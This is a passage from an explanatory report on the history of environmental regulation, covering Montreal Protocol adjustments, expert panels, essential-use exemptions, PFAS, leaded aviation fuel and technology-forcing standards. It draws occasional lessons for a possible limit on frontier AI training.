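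Article 6 required the parties to reassess the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, with advice from panels of experts. They could change the limits on a listed chemical through an "adjustment". They had to try for consensus first, but as a last resort two-thirds of those voting could decide, provided they represented at least half of consumption. An adjustment bound every party, including those that had voted against it, and normally took effect six months after formal notice, without a new treaty to negotiate or ratify. Adding a chemical to the list was slower because it required an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

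The parties soon had reason to use these powers. In March 1988 an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had been declining well outside Antarctica, and that CFCs might be wholly or partly responsible. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, estimated that world use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 would fall by only 15 to 35 per cent by 1999 even if every country joined, largely because the treaty let developing countries increase their use. UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989) concluded that chlorine in the atmosphere would at least double during the next century even if every country complied with the 1987 limits.

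The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) records that the parties adopted their first adjustments in London on 29 June 1990, based on the Article 6 assessments. The adjustments, which took effect on 7 March 1991, required industrial countries to end their consumption of CFCs by 2000. In Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties brought the deadline forward to the start of 1996, with exemptions for essential uses. According to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, that adjustment bound all parties from 22 September 1993. At the same two meetings, the parties also agreed amendments that covered more chemicals, including carbon tetrachloride in 1990 and HCFCs in 1992.

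Canan, Andersen and colleagues (2015) call this approach "start and strengthen" in *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change*. The original halving was modest, but it gave companies a date to plan for. The parties revised the phase-out dates but never set a condition under which companies could return to unrestricted use of CFCs.

### What the technology panel did

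Governments set up four expert panels in October 1988, before the treaty had even entered into force. They covered atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics. The technology panel's report drew on 110 experts from 22 countries, who worked in separate groups on refrigeration, foams, solvents, aerosols and halons. Its main conclusion was that the world could cut its use of the five CFCs by 95 to 98 per cent by 2000. The draft report gave a forecast for each use:

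| Use | What the panel thought feasible in 1989 | What this depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Aerosols | Phase-out, except for some medical and minor uses | Existing options |
| Foams | A cut of 60–70% by 1993 and virtual phase-out by 1995 | Largely on new HCFCs |
| Solvents (CFC-113) | Phase-out by 2000 | Partly on HCFCs, but also on water, alcohol and methods that need no cleaning |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | New designs at once in many areas, with full substitution in 15–20 years | Replacement of old equipment |
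| Halons | A cut of 50–60% by 1997 | Keeping halons for essential uses and managing existing stocks |

Ten years earlier, RAND had put the limit for the United States at a quarter, and the National Academy had put it at a half. The comparison isn't exact, because the panel was forecasting for the whole world and had seen new chemicals come close to production. Its figure also assumed that these chemicals would pass toxicity tests whose final results were at least two years away. But Parson found that the panel's judgements usually proved accurate or somewhat cautious.

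In Parson's explanation, the engineers who run a factory are the best judges of whether it can do without CFC-113. Their time is valuable, and no company wants to spend it helping a regulator write a rule against the company. So most attempts to assess alternatives produce either vague advice or a defence of current practice, as the 1979 studies did.

By late 1988 the halving was already agreed, and stricter limits looked likely. A company that depended on CFCs now had to reduce its use of them whether or not it helped the regulators, and the panel let the company's engineers work on the problem with engineers from other companies, with protection from antitrust law. Even the largest firms could not assemble so much expertise on their own. Most participants came from companies that used CFCs. The organisers at first excluded CFC manufacturers, whom negotiators distrusted after years of obstruction,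 and admitted them only in 1990, after the first assessment.

The panel also had to keep companies from using it to promote their products, so its organisers put people with similar expertise but different commercial interests in the same group. If an engineer exaggerated the merits of one company's solvent, someone from a rival firm knew enough to object. Makers of alternatives wanted a fast transition, while the companies that would have to buy those alternatives faced higher costs if it happened too fast.

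While assessing whether a reduction was possible, the engineers sometimes also found a way to make it, then persuaded others in their industries to do the same. The parties could set a stricter limit at the next review because companies had already made deeper cuts than the last one required.

### Other explanations for the success

Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, found few patents or scientific articles before 1987 that mentioned any of 14 candidate replacements for CFCs. Their number was roughly flat until then, and both counts rose steeply afterwards. The paper tested the common view that there was no real deadlock to break because industry already had substitutes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for example, has written that American manufacturers had begun to move to safe alternatives before the agreement.

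Dugoua compared these molecules with industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone, to separate the treaty's effect from a general rise in research. On this comparison, the treaty increased patents by about 400 per cent and articles by about 500 per cent. A second method, which uses a weighted mixture of the comparison chemicals to get a closer match, gave smaller increases of about 135 and 180 per cent. Patents rose gradually, whereas companies that had been hiding finished inventions until the treaty made them valuable would probably have filed a burst of patents straight after it was signed.

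This is good evidence that not everything was ready in 1987. Chemists had known about many of the molecules for decades but still had to learn whether they were toxic, how to make them cheaply and how to redesign equipment for them. It is weaker evidence that the treaty alone caused the research, because the scientists' report of March 1988, which made tighter limits more likely, also affected the CFC substitutes but not the comparison chemicals. Dugoua found a similar rise in patents for molecules that were not used in consumer products, which suggests that pressure from shoppers was not the main cause. Companies may still have been responding to the news by preparing for stricter rules.

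Patent counts also cannot show how much the panels contributed, as opposed to the limits. The dates suggest that the limits, or the threat of stricter ones, came first. Du Pont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, told EPA on 24 March 1988 that it would stop making them as soon as substitutes were available, with a target of 2000. In July and September it announced plans to produce three alternatives commercially. This was before governments set up the panels in October.

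The producers' commercial interests explain much of this. CFCs were cheap, so a producer that invested in a costlier replacement needed its customers to lose the option of buying CFCs. A treaty removed that option for everyone at once. The large chemical companies also had the money to develop replacements. Du Pont expected to spend more than $30 million on alternatives in 1988, and its British rival ICI was spending about $83 million. This helps explain why Du Pont could support a phase-out in 1988 after the industry had opposed regulation for years. But its profits from a replacement depended on regulation, which is why the industry had abandoned its research in 1981.

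The commercial explanation is much weaker for the other uses. The technology panel expected HCFCs to take up to 30 per cent of the CFC market and HFCs another 10 per cent. The remaining 60 per cent would go to different products and processes, such as washing circuit boards with water, and Du Pont had little to gain from telling its customers about those. The companies that used CFCs had to find them, and Parson's explanation is most convincing here. The panels helped the search for substitutes spread to uses where there was no new chemical to sell, though they probably did not start it. They also gave governments an estimate of feasibility that industry could not easily dismiss.

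Parson also describes when such panels fail. If companies think they can block further limits, they don't send their best people. If a judgement could make or ruin a particular firm, its experts keep what they know to themselves. Both problems could affect a panel on frontier AI training, because developers don't yet face a limit and a handful of competing companies employ many of the relevant experts. The ozone panels could recruit engineers from thousands of businesses that used CFCs, and many of those engineers knew as much about the substitutes as the people selling them. Customers of AI companies rarely know how to train a frontier model. The ozone panels could also use a substitute's ozone-depleting potential to check whether it met the treaty's main requirement, while AI researchers have no agreed equivalent.

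### Substitutes that nobody had to review

The treaty limited only the chemicals on its list and left the safety of other chemicals to national governments. The Soviet delegate had noticed this in Montreal and asked for a scientific review of how the alternatives would affect health and the environment.

In February 1989 GAO warned that a large gap in American law let companies produce most of the likely CFC substitutes "in any amount, and for any use" without telling EPA. The Toxic Substances Control Act, which EPA was about to use against asbestos, required a company to notify EPA before it made a new chemical, but "new" meant absent from an official inventory of more than 62,000 substances. The inventory already included most of the likely substitutes, among them HFC-134a and some that nobody had ever made commercially.

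EPA planned to rely mainly on voluntary cooperation to find out whether the substitutes were safe. It had already tried this in December 1987, when it asked seven American producers of CFCs and halons what substitutes they were testing. Two did not supply the information. GAO recommended that EPA use its legal powers to demand unpublished safety studies and require advance notice of important new uses. EPA staff argued that voluntary agreements would be quicker.

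There was good reason to check the substitutes. HCFC-133a had looked like a possible one until it caused tumours in rats, and EPA scientists were concerned that related molecules might do the same. One of these was HCFC-123, the leading candidate to replace CFC-11 in foam. Companies were paying attention to the risk, and Du Pont had dropped HCFC-133a and two other candidates because they were toxic. But each company made its own decision, and a less careful one could have decided differently. EPA also had a reason to be lenient with substitutes, since every delay kept CFCs in use longer.

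Congress closed much of the gap in 1990 by amending the Clean Air Act. Companies now had to notify EPA before they sold a substitute for an ozone-depleting chemical, even if the substitute was already in the inventory. In 1994 EPA set up the Significant New Alternatives Policy programme, which reviews these substitutes and publishes lists of acceptable and unacceptable ones. As under the French asbestos decree, a substitute need not be harmless, but EPA also compares it with the other alternatives for the same use, considering toxicity, flammability and effects on ozone and the climate.

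### HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

HFCs have almost no ozone-depleting potential because they contain no chlorine or bromine. A country that replaced every tonne of CFC-12 with HFC-134a therefore removed all of that CFC-12 from its weighted total. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-134a warms the planet more than a thousand times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide.

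Scientists knew about this problem from the start. The preamble to the 1987 treaty mentioned the possible climatic effects of the chemicals it covered, and a table in the 1989 draft report listed warming potentials next to ozone-depleting potentials for the proposed substitutes. Governments had both measures but based the limits only on ozone-depleting potential.

Allowing HFCs was still sensible at the time. CFCs warm the climate too, and CFC-12 does so several times more strongly than HFC-134a. Waiting for a refrigerant that was harmless in every respect would have prolonged the use of chemicals that were worse for both ozone and the climate. Canan and colleagues, one of whom had co-chaired the technology panel, estimate that by 2015 about 85 per cent of the ozone-depleting greenhouse gases had given way to alternatives with a low warming potential, and the other 15 per cent to HFCs. But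 demand for refrigeration and air conditioning kept growing, and the treaty did not limit the HFCs that would meet it. EPA estimated that restricting them could avoid emissions equivalent to more than 90 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050.

The parties could not deal with this through an adjustment because HFCs were not on the list, so they adopted an amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. This was 27 years after the draft report had set out the warming potentials. The treaty now has a separate article on HFCs (UNEP, *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*). Most industrial countries must cut their use by 85 per cent by 2036, and developing countries have later dates. Use is calculated as in the example of CFC-11 and CFC-113, but with warming potentials as the weights.

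In 2015 the US EPA used its programme for vetting substitutes to declare HFCs unacceptable for some uses where it had previously accepted them. A federal appeals court ruled in *Mexichem Fluor v. EPA* (2017) that the agency could not make companies give up HFCs if they had already switched to them, because the law let EPA control only the replacement of ozone-depleting chemicals, which these companies had already completed. EPA did not get clear authority to phase down HFCs until Congress passed a separate law in December 2020.

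## Exemptions for uses that have no substitute

When the ban on making and importing CFCs took effect in industrial countries in January 1996, many people with asthma still depended on metered-dose inhalers, small pressurised cans that used CFCs to propel a measured puff of medicine. According to APCTT's *Complete phase-out of ozone-depleting CFCs* (2016), CFC-free replacements were not yet available. The parties to the Montreal Protocol gave inhalers an essential-use exemption rather than postpone the whole ban until replacements were ready.

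Seidel, Huang and Andersen (2016), in *Approaches to Structuring a High Ambient Temperature Exemption*, argue that exemptions helped make the Montreal Protocol strict. Governments accepted early phase-out dates because they knew they could ask for more time for uses that had no substitute. But a company with an exemption has less reason to look for a substitute, and it may keep renewing the exemption indefinitely if renewal is easy.

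### The test and the application

The parties adopted the rules for these exemptions in Copenhagen in 1992, at the meeting that set the 1996 deadline. Under UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*, a use is essential only if it meets two conditions. It must be necessary for health or safety, or "critical for the functioning of society", which includes cultural and intellectual life. It must also have no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. A CFC deodorant fails the first condition, even if it is hard to replace. A halon fire extinguisher meets the first condition but fails the second if another type of extinguisher can put out the same fire.

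Even when a use passes the test, more of the chemical can be made for it only if users have taken all economically feasible steps to reduce use and emissions, and existing or recycled stocks are insufficient. Some governments asked for new halons for 1994, the first year of the halon ban. The parties approved none, because most uses had alternatives and stored halon was enough for the rest. Firefighters could keep using halon because the ban covered production and imports but not use.

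The UNEP Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Handbook on Essential Use Nominations* (2005) sets out the calendar for exemptions. An inhaler manufacturer that wanted CFCs for 2007 applied to its own government in the autumn of 2005, because companies could not apply to the treaty's members directly. If the government agreed, it sent a nomination to the treaty's secretariat by 31 January 2006. The applicant had to list the alternatives it had investigated and explain why they were inadequate. A committee of specialists reviewed the answers, sometimes after visiting the factory, and the panel reported by 30 April. A working group of the parties discussed the report in the summer, and the full meeting decided in the autumn. The company then had to find a willing supplier, because an exemption did not oblige anyone to make CFCs.

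The exemption covered a stated quantity of one chemical for a stated period. The panel reviewed the quantity every year, and every two years it asked whether the use was still essential. If a government did not nominate the use again, the exemption ended.

### CFC inhalers

The parties exempted 13,870 tonnes of CFCs for 1996, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Summary by year of essential use exemptions*. This total covers every exempted use, but inhalers were by far the largest. The European Commission's *Strategy for the phaseout of CFCs in metered dose inhalers* (1998) put worldwide CFC use in inhalers at about 10,000 tonnes a year, for some 500 million inhalers.

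The total fell to 6,793 tonnes for 2001, rose back to 7,720 by 2004, then dropped to 3,321 for 2005 and 682 for 2009. It jumped to 2,488 tonnes in 2010, when the CFC ban took effect in developing countries and their inhaler manufacturers needed exemptions too. By 2012 it had fallen to 908 tonnes.

The parties made the exemption harder to keep as substitutes appeared. From 1996 they asked companies to show that they were researching alternatives "with all due diligence", alone or with others. In 2000 they decided that any CFC inhaler approved after the end of that year would have to pass the two-part test individually, so companies could no longer rely on the general exemption to launch new CFC products. In 2003 they asked industrial countries to file a plan with a date for their last request for CFCs for inhalers whose only active ingredient was salbutamol, a common drug for asthma attacks.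 After the 2005 meeting, a country without such a plan would get no more CFCs for any inhaler.

The sharpest fall in the exempted total came soon after that last decision, which suggests that the required end date helped. It may not have been the main cause, since CFC-free inhalers were reaching the market in the same years. A British minister had told Parliament in 1999 that the exemption would last only until an "adequate range" of these inhalers was available, which he expected in the European Union within two to five years (Hansard's *HC Deb 10 May 1999 vol 331 cc6-7W* (1999)). A range was necessary because a patient who needs one drug can't simply use a CFC-free version of another. The European Commission therefore expected the exemption to end product by product.

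The worldwide phase-out of CFCs in inhalers took much longer than the minister estimated. The industry body EFCTC (2015) reported that inhalers used about 300 tonnes of CFCs in 2013 and that 2015 would be the last year of exemptions. Most new propellant inhalers used HFC-134a, a greenhouse gas.

### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that growers inject into soil before planting to kill worms, fungi and weeds. Millers and food companies also use it to fumigate buildings and stored crops. It releases bromine, which destroys ozone, so the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase it out by 2005 in industrial countries and by 2015 in developing ones.

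As Seidel and colleagues note, the parties adopted a different test for methyl bromide in 1997, for "critical" rather than essential uses. A government could nominate a use if it determined that going without the gas would cause "a significant market disruption" and that growers had no feasible alternative suited to their crops and circumstances. Using the gas on strawberries would have had little chance of passing the essential-use test, because society functions without strawberries, but it could qualify as critical if growers stood to lose enough of their harvest.

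The parties could not agree on the amounts for 2005 at their annual meeting in 2003 and had to hold an extraordinary meeting the following March. The United States received roughly 9,500 tonnes for 2005, more than a third of what it had used in 1991. Governments kept arguing about renewals for years, but the quantities fell. Australia, Canada and the United States together asked for 38 tonnes for 2017, and four developing countries asked for 497 tonnes for 2016, according to UNEP Ozone Secretariat records. A 2026 compliance paper from the Secretariat lists only one country with a critical-use exemption for 2025.

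Other uses of methyl bromide escaped this process. The limits never applied to the gas that exporters use to fumigate goods before shipment, because many importing countries require it. In an emergency, a government could use up to 20 tonnes by notifying the secretariat, and the experts would review the decision afterwards. For other ozone-depleting chemicals, governments needed the secretariat's approval first. Several countries also used much of their methyl bromide to fumigate moist dates, for which there was no substitute. The parties set no end date for this use and agreed not to examine whether those countries had broken their limits until two years after the technology panel had found a substitute.

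Both exemptions took about twenty years to shrink to almost nothing, so the looser test did not obviously slow the transition, though it gave governments more to argue about. Doctors can say fairly clearly whether patients need an inhaler. But almost any increase in growers' costs disrupts a market somewhat, and somebody has to decide how much disruption is significant.

The substitutes also differed in how widely they could be used. An inhaler that works in France will work in Canada once the Canadian authorities approve it. A soil treatment that works in one valley may fail in the next because the soil is wetter or the pest is different, so governments had to make the case crop by crop and region by region. Drug companies also had a reason to develop CFC-free inhalers because they could sell them, whereas strawberry growers could not be expected to invent a fumigant and would probably just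 pay more for a new one. The critical-use rules required the nominating government to provide evidence of research into alternatives, but they did not require the growers who used the gas to do that research.

### PFAS exceptions with an end date

PFAS are the persistent fluorinated chemicals in the replacements for asbestos diaphragms and in products such as waterproof clothing, firefighting foam and medical devices. The European Union is considering a ban on the whole family of thousands of chemicals. The proposal, from five national authorities, would ban every PFAS "unless specifically derogated", in the words of National Law Review's *Second Public Consultation on PFAS EU Restriction Just Started* (2026). A derogation is an exception written into the law for a particular use, so companies with that use would not need the yearly permission that inhaler manufacturers had to apply for.

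Most of the proposed exceptions have a time limit. 3E, a compliance firm, says the limits typically range from five to twelve years, depending on what alternatives are available. Consumer products would generally get less time than industrial ones, according to Linklaters' *Revision of EU PFAS restriction proposal*.

Two committees of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) assessed the proposed EU restriction on PFAS. The risk committee favoured a full ban, while the committee on costs and benefits preferred a ban with exceptions (Linklaters, *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase*). The risk committee also wanted conditions on any exception. These include labels and instructions for safe use and disposal (ECHA, 2026), as well as a PFAS management plan for each site and emissions monitoring (CDX).

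The second committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. The European Commission must now draft the law, which goes to the member states and then to the European Parliament and Council for scrutiny (Arnold & Porter, *ECHA Committees Advance Broad PFAS Restriction Under REACH*, 2026). Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that legislation is due in early 2027, and the exceptions could still change before then.

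The ban would cover any use that the law does not list, so a lack of evidence would count against the user. In March, the committee on costs and benefits had not assessed some sectors fully enough to judge whether they should be exempt. Companies in those sectors have a strong reason to produce the evidence, but also a reason to make the alternatives look worse than they are.

A fixed end date lets companies plan ahead and avoids yearly bargaining like that over methyl bromide, but lawmakers have to guess how long finding a substitute will take. If somebody finds one in the third year of a twelve-year exemption, companies can go on using PFAS for another nine. If nobody does, lawmakers have to extend the exemption or let the product disappear. Environmental groups want few exemptions and strict time limits, according to EEB's *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS “forever chemicals”*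 (2026). That approach makes sense for raincoats but would be much riskier for heart valves.

### A duty to keep selling leaded fuel

The United States took lead out of petrol for cars decades ago but left it in the fuel for small piston-engine aircraft. Lead raises the octane rating, which keeps the fuel from igniting too early and damaging the engine. More than 220,000 aircraft use aviation gasoline, according to Inside Climate News' *The Clock Is Ticking on Leaded Aviation Fuel*, and the standard grade, 100LL, is leaded. Lead harms the brain and nervous system, and children near airports can take it in from the air or contaminated soil.

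In a 2024 aviation law, Congress required any airport that sold leaded fuel in 2022 to keep selling it until the end of 2030, or until the airport has an unleaded replacement that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has authorised for nearly all piston-engine aircraft and that meets an accepted fuel standard (National Academies' *Understanding the Transition to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026)). Leaded fuel therefore stays on the market until someone shows that a new product can replace it, whereas an essential-use exemption keeps an old product on the market only if someone shows that it is still needed.

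The law requires the FAA to plan for an unleaded fleet by the end of 2030 "to the extent practicable", but it does not ban leaded fuel from that date. EAGLE, the joint government and industry programme for the transition, describes the date as "a goal, not a cutoff". If no replacement is ready, airports will be free to stop selling leaded fuel, but the law will not require them to.

Santa Clara County in California tried to move faster and stopped selling leaded fuel at its two airports in January 2022, after a study found raised blood lead levels in children living near one of them. In March 2025 the FAA found that the county had broken the conditions of its federal grants and told it to allow the fuel again. The county appealed, and as of August 2026 it was still not selling the fuel.

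The FAA (2026) published its transition plan on 30 July 2026, when three high-octane unleaded fuels were being tested. One of them, G100UL, has been approved since 2022 for all spark-ignition aeroplane engines, but each owner has to buy the paperwork from its developer. According to AOPA's *FAA refines unleaded fuel transition framework*, the other two, 100R and UL100E, should get fleet-wide approval in 2027. The FAA has concluded that a "drop-in" replacement is not feasible, because none of the three matches every chemical property of leaded fuel. Almost every aircraft will need at least new labels and documents, and some may need new engine parts. Only 212 airports sold any unleaded aviation fuel when the plan came out. An FAA specialist estimated that setting up distribution for a new fuel would take another 18 to 24 months, which leaves little time to spare before 2030.

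Swift Fuels, which makes the lower-octane unleaded fuel UL94, told Inside Climate News that about 70 per cent of the piston fleet can use it. But the company has sold only 5.8 million gallons of unleaded fuel since 2015, while American aircraft burn about 180 million gallons of leaded fuel each year. An airport that sells UL94 must still supply leaded fuel, because the law requires a replacement to suit nearly all aircraft. The airport therefore needs a second set of tanks and pumps, which many cannot afford. In protecting pilots who have no substitute, the law also makes leaded fuel the easy choice for everyone else. An exemption limited to engines that need high octane would put more pressure on other pilots to switch, but small airports would then have to supply two fuels or turn some pilots away.

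### Who proves, who searches and what happens at the end

| Use | Who has to show what | If nobody acts | Who has to look for a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC inhalers | The company and its government, that no acceptable substitute exists | Permission ends | The company, as a condition of the exemption |
| Methyl bromide | The government, that losing the gas would disrupt a market and growers have no suitable alternative | Permission ends | The government must show that research is under way |
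| PFAS (proposed) | Companies that want an exception, that alternatives are missing | Most exceptions end on a fixed date | Mainly the companies, because of the end date |
| Leaded aviation fuel | Developers of new fuels, that theirs is safe in nearly all aircraft | Sales can continue; the duty to sell ends after 2030 | Fuel developers, with tests by the FAA |

The inhaler rules gave companies the clearest reason to end their own need for an exemption, because they had to justify each request and keep looking for a replacement. A duty to search is most useful when the exemption holder can do the research. When it can't, as with growers and pilots, a fee on the exempted use could pay someone else to do it, though none of these four schemes relied on such a fee.

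These exemptions also worked because the harm from CFCs depends on how much is used. Using 682 tonnes does roughly a twentieth of the damage of using 13,870, so the parties could approve some requests by mistake and still limit the damage. A ban on frontier AI training might not have this margin for error. If its supporters are right, a single exempted training run could produce the system they fear.

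## Setting a limit that no existing technology meets

An exemption leaves an old product in use until somebody finds a substitute. A regulator who wants the substitute sooner can set a limit that no existing product meets and a deadline for companies to meet it. Economists call such a performance standard technology-forcing. The research group Equitable Growth (2016) considers the US Clean Air Act of 1970 probably the most famous example, and notes that firms could either develop their own device or license somebody else's. In 1989, EPA similarly hoped that companies would find substitutes for the asbestos products that nobody could yet replace.

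Companies often reply that the limit is impossible to meet. The regulator then has to judge a forecast about technology that does not exist, and, as with CFCs, the companies hold most of the evidence.

### Car exhaust and the catalytic converter

According to the D.C. Circuit's 1973 appeals ruling in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, the first national limits on car emissions required no more than existing technology could achieve. Progress was slow, and in 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls.

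In December 1970 Congress required new cars, from the 1975 model year, to emit at least 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburnt fuel) than the 1970 limits allowed. EPA set the new limits at 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile, and a car had to stay within both for 50,000 miles. Carmakers could ask for a single one-year suspension but had to show that effective technology was not available. The National Academy of Sciences was to study that question independently.

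Five companies applied for a suspension in the spring of 1972. The most promising device was the catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust pipe in which a metal such as platinum helps turn pollutants into carbon dioxide and water. Carmakers and their suppliers had tested about 500 vehicles with various devices, but only one vehicle had met the limits, and none had met them after 50,000 miles. EPA refused the suspension because it predicted that the companies could comply in time.

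EPA predicted this by multiplying a car's emissions at 4,000 miles by a factor for the ageing of its equipment. One Chrysler car emitted 0.27 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles. EPA assumed that owners would replace the converter once and used a factor of 0.67, which gave 0.18 grams at 50,000 miles. With the National Academy's factor of 2.5, the result would have been 0.68 grams, well over the limit. General Motors had done little testing of the best type of converter, so EPA started from the untreated emissions of a General Motors car and assumed that a converter tested mainly on Fords would clean them equally well.

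An EPA official argued that refusing to suspend the limits was less risky than suspending them. EPA could still relax the limits later if nobody could comply, but it could not recover the lost year if it suspended them and the technology turned out to work. The judges disagreed, because relaxing the limits late would hurt whichever company had tried hardest to meet them. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors. If Ford equipped its factories for converters and EPA then relaxed the limits to let General Motors keep selling cars, Ford would be left with cars that cost more and drove worse. The judges also thought that a one-year delay would do little harm to the air, since 1974 models already emitted 80 per cent less hydrocarbon than cars without controls, but that a shortage of legal cars could put many people out of work.

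The court therefore sent the decision back to EPA in February 1973. The carmakers had to prove that the technology was not available, but their test results were enough to do so unless EPA could show that its own prediction was reliable. The judges still wanted the limits to apply in 1976, and argued that a brief "safety valve" made it easier to enforce a drastic rule strictly.

EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, granted the suspension that April. His ruling, which appears in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), set interim limits and made them stricter in California:

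| | Hydrocarbons (grams per mile) | Carbon monoxide (grams per mile) |
|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| 1974 national limit | 3.0 | 28 |
| 1975 interim limit outside California | 1.5 | 15 |
| 1975 interim limit in California | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Original 1975 limit | 0.41 | 3.4 |

Ruckelshaus expected the California limits to require converters on every new car sold in the state, about a tenth of the national market. Each company would learn to mass-produce converters before it had to fit them everywhere, and a manufacturing fault would not stop car production across the country.

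Cars with catalytic converters went on sale in 1975. Lead ruins the catalyst, so EPA also required unleaded petrol for these cars, as *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* describes. Honda instead designed an engine that did not need a converter. The California Air Resources Board's *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline* (2026) lists a car with this engine as the first certified to the 1975 standards. A design standard requiring converters would have given Honda no reason to build the engine.

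Congress later postponed the deadlines again, to 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide. Drivers also paid for the cleaner air. The National Academy had warned that controlling a third pollutant, nitrogen oxides, could reduce fuel economy by up to 12 per cent. But by 1995 the average vehicle in California emitted 80 per cent less hydrocarbon than in 1970. The carmakers had reasonable doubts about meeting the 1975 deadline, but those doubts would have been a poor reason to abandon the limit.

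### Vinyl chloride in factories

Until 1974, American factories that handled vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC, worked to an exposure limit of 500 parts per million (ppm). That year, the manufacturer B. F. Goodrich reported that three workers from one plant had died of a very rare liver cancer. In April, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit to 50 ppm. Days later, an industry-funded study found the same cancer in mice exposed to 50 ppm. In October, OSHA set a limit of 1 ppm, averaged over eight hours.

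According to the Second Circuit's decision in *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975), no expert could identify a safe level of exposure to vinyl chloride, so OSHA set the limit at 1 ppm, roughly the lowest concentration that instruments could detect.

In March 1974 the chemical manufacturers' association said that any limit below 50 ppm would mean "liquidation of a major industry", according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Quote* collection, which advocates of regulation compiled. In July a representative of Hooker Chemical testified that its plants could not operate under the proposed limit, and predicted at least 50,000 lost jobs. OSHA's own consultants doubted that engineering could get average exposure below 2–5 ppm in plants that made the gas, or below 10–15 ppm in plants that turned it into PVC.

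OSHA conceded that factories would not reach 1 ppm for every job in the near future, but expected them to reach it for most jobs most of the time. It had some evidence for this, since Goodrich had cut average exposure at several plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 ppm within months. Workers would wear respirators where engineering controls did not bring exposure down to the limit.

The court upheld the limit in January 1975, holding that the government "is not restricted by the status quo" and may require companies to develop new technology. The Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* says the judges dealt "almost cursorily" with whether industry could comply. They had less reason to worry about compliance than the judges in the car case, because a PVC plant could keep running if its workers wore respirators, while a carmaker whose converters failed could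 not legally have sold its cars.

The plants that made vinyl chloride and PVC complied fully within 18 months, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995). They sealed leaks, improved ventilation and automated their processes. Within a year, a company was also selling a new "stripping" process, unforeseen during the debate, that improved PVC resin production and reduced exposure. OSHA's consultants had estimated a total cost of about $1 billion, but companies spent $228–278 million. Production capacity fell only modestly, and the industry later grew. The United States made about 5.4 billion pounds of PVC a year at the time of the ruling. By 2002, the United States and Canada together made about 15 billion, according to the *Short History of Vinyl Chloride Regulation*.

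### California's electric cars

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board required large carmakers to sell zero-emission vehicles, which in practice meant battery-electric cars. These had to make up 2 per cent of each company's sales in the state from 1998, 5 per cent from 2001 and 10 per cent from 2003. Collantes notes in *The California Zero-Emission Vehicle Mandate* that the board planned to review the programme every two years.

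The car and oil industries argued that batteries would not be good enough by 1998 for electric cars that people would want to buy. The board came to agree about the date. In December 1995, a panel of four battery experts reported that advanced batteries would not reach the market until 2000 or 2001. Until then, carmakers would have to rely mainly on lead-acid batteries. One critic of the mandate complained that these gave General Motors' electric car a range of only 60–70 miles and needed replacing every two or three years.

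In March 1996 the board dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002 but kept the 10 per cent for 2003. The California Air Resources Board's *Final Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking* (1996) accepts that a large launch of poor cars could "poison" the market and set the programme back by far more than five years. In exchange, seven carmakers agreed to test advanced batteries in customers' cars and to sell cleaner petrol cars nationwide, which would make up for the lost emission cuts. When some supporters of the mandate asked why the board had not lowered the percentages instead, it replied that even 2 per cent was too risky with the batteries then available.

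The 2003 requirement was also weakened. The board reduced it in 2001, and General Motors and DaimlerChrysler won a federal injunction in 2002 with the Justice Department's support. Automotive Fleet (2003) reported that in March 2003 the board proposed letting companies sell more hybrids and fuel-cell cars instead of battery cars.

In 2007 *Learning from California's Zero-Emission Vehicle Program* concluded that battery cars had not improved in cost and performance and that the state should try a different programme. The Public Policy Institute of California, which published the essay, also said that repeated changes to the existing programme had sent companies uncertain signals about demand and might have slowed innovation. The essay's conclusion seemed sensible at the time, but by the third quarter of 2025 zero-emission vehicles made up 29.1 per cent of new cars sold in the state, according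 to the Daily Bruin (2025), nearly three times the share once required for 2003. Some of those buyers were probably hurrying to claim federal tax credits that were about to end.

It is hard to say how much of this the mandate caused. The board credited its 1990 rule with significant advances in batteries even as it postponed the deadline. But public money helped too, and in 2000 California was offering rebates of up to $9,000 per vehicle. The mandate lost much of its force in 2025, when the federal government revoked California's permission to set its own rules. The history does show that the original timetable was badly wrong, and that a regulator looking at the results in 2007 could easily have concluded that the technology would never work.

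### When forcing works

Technology forcing depends on being able to measure the result easily. A laboratory can test a car's exhaust in an afternoon, and a factory can sample its air. Instruments were essential for vinyl chloride because workers cannot smell the gas until it reaches about 3,000 ppm, according to the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. But companies may learn to pass the test without meeting the limit. In 2015 the California board discovered that Volkswagen had installed devices in its diesel cars to evade the standards. Regulators could catch this because they could measure the same pollutants in other ways.

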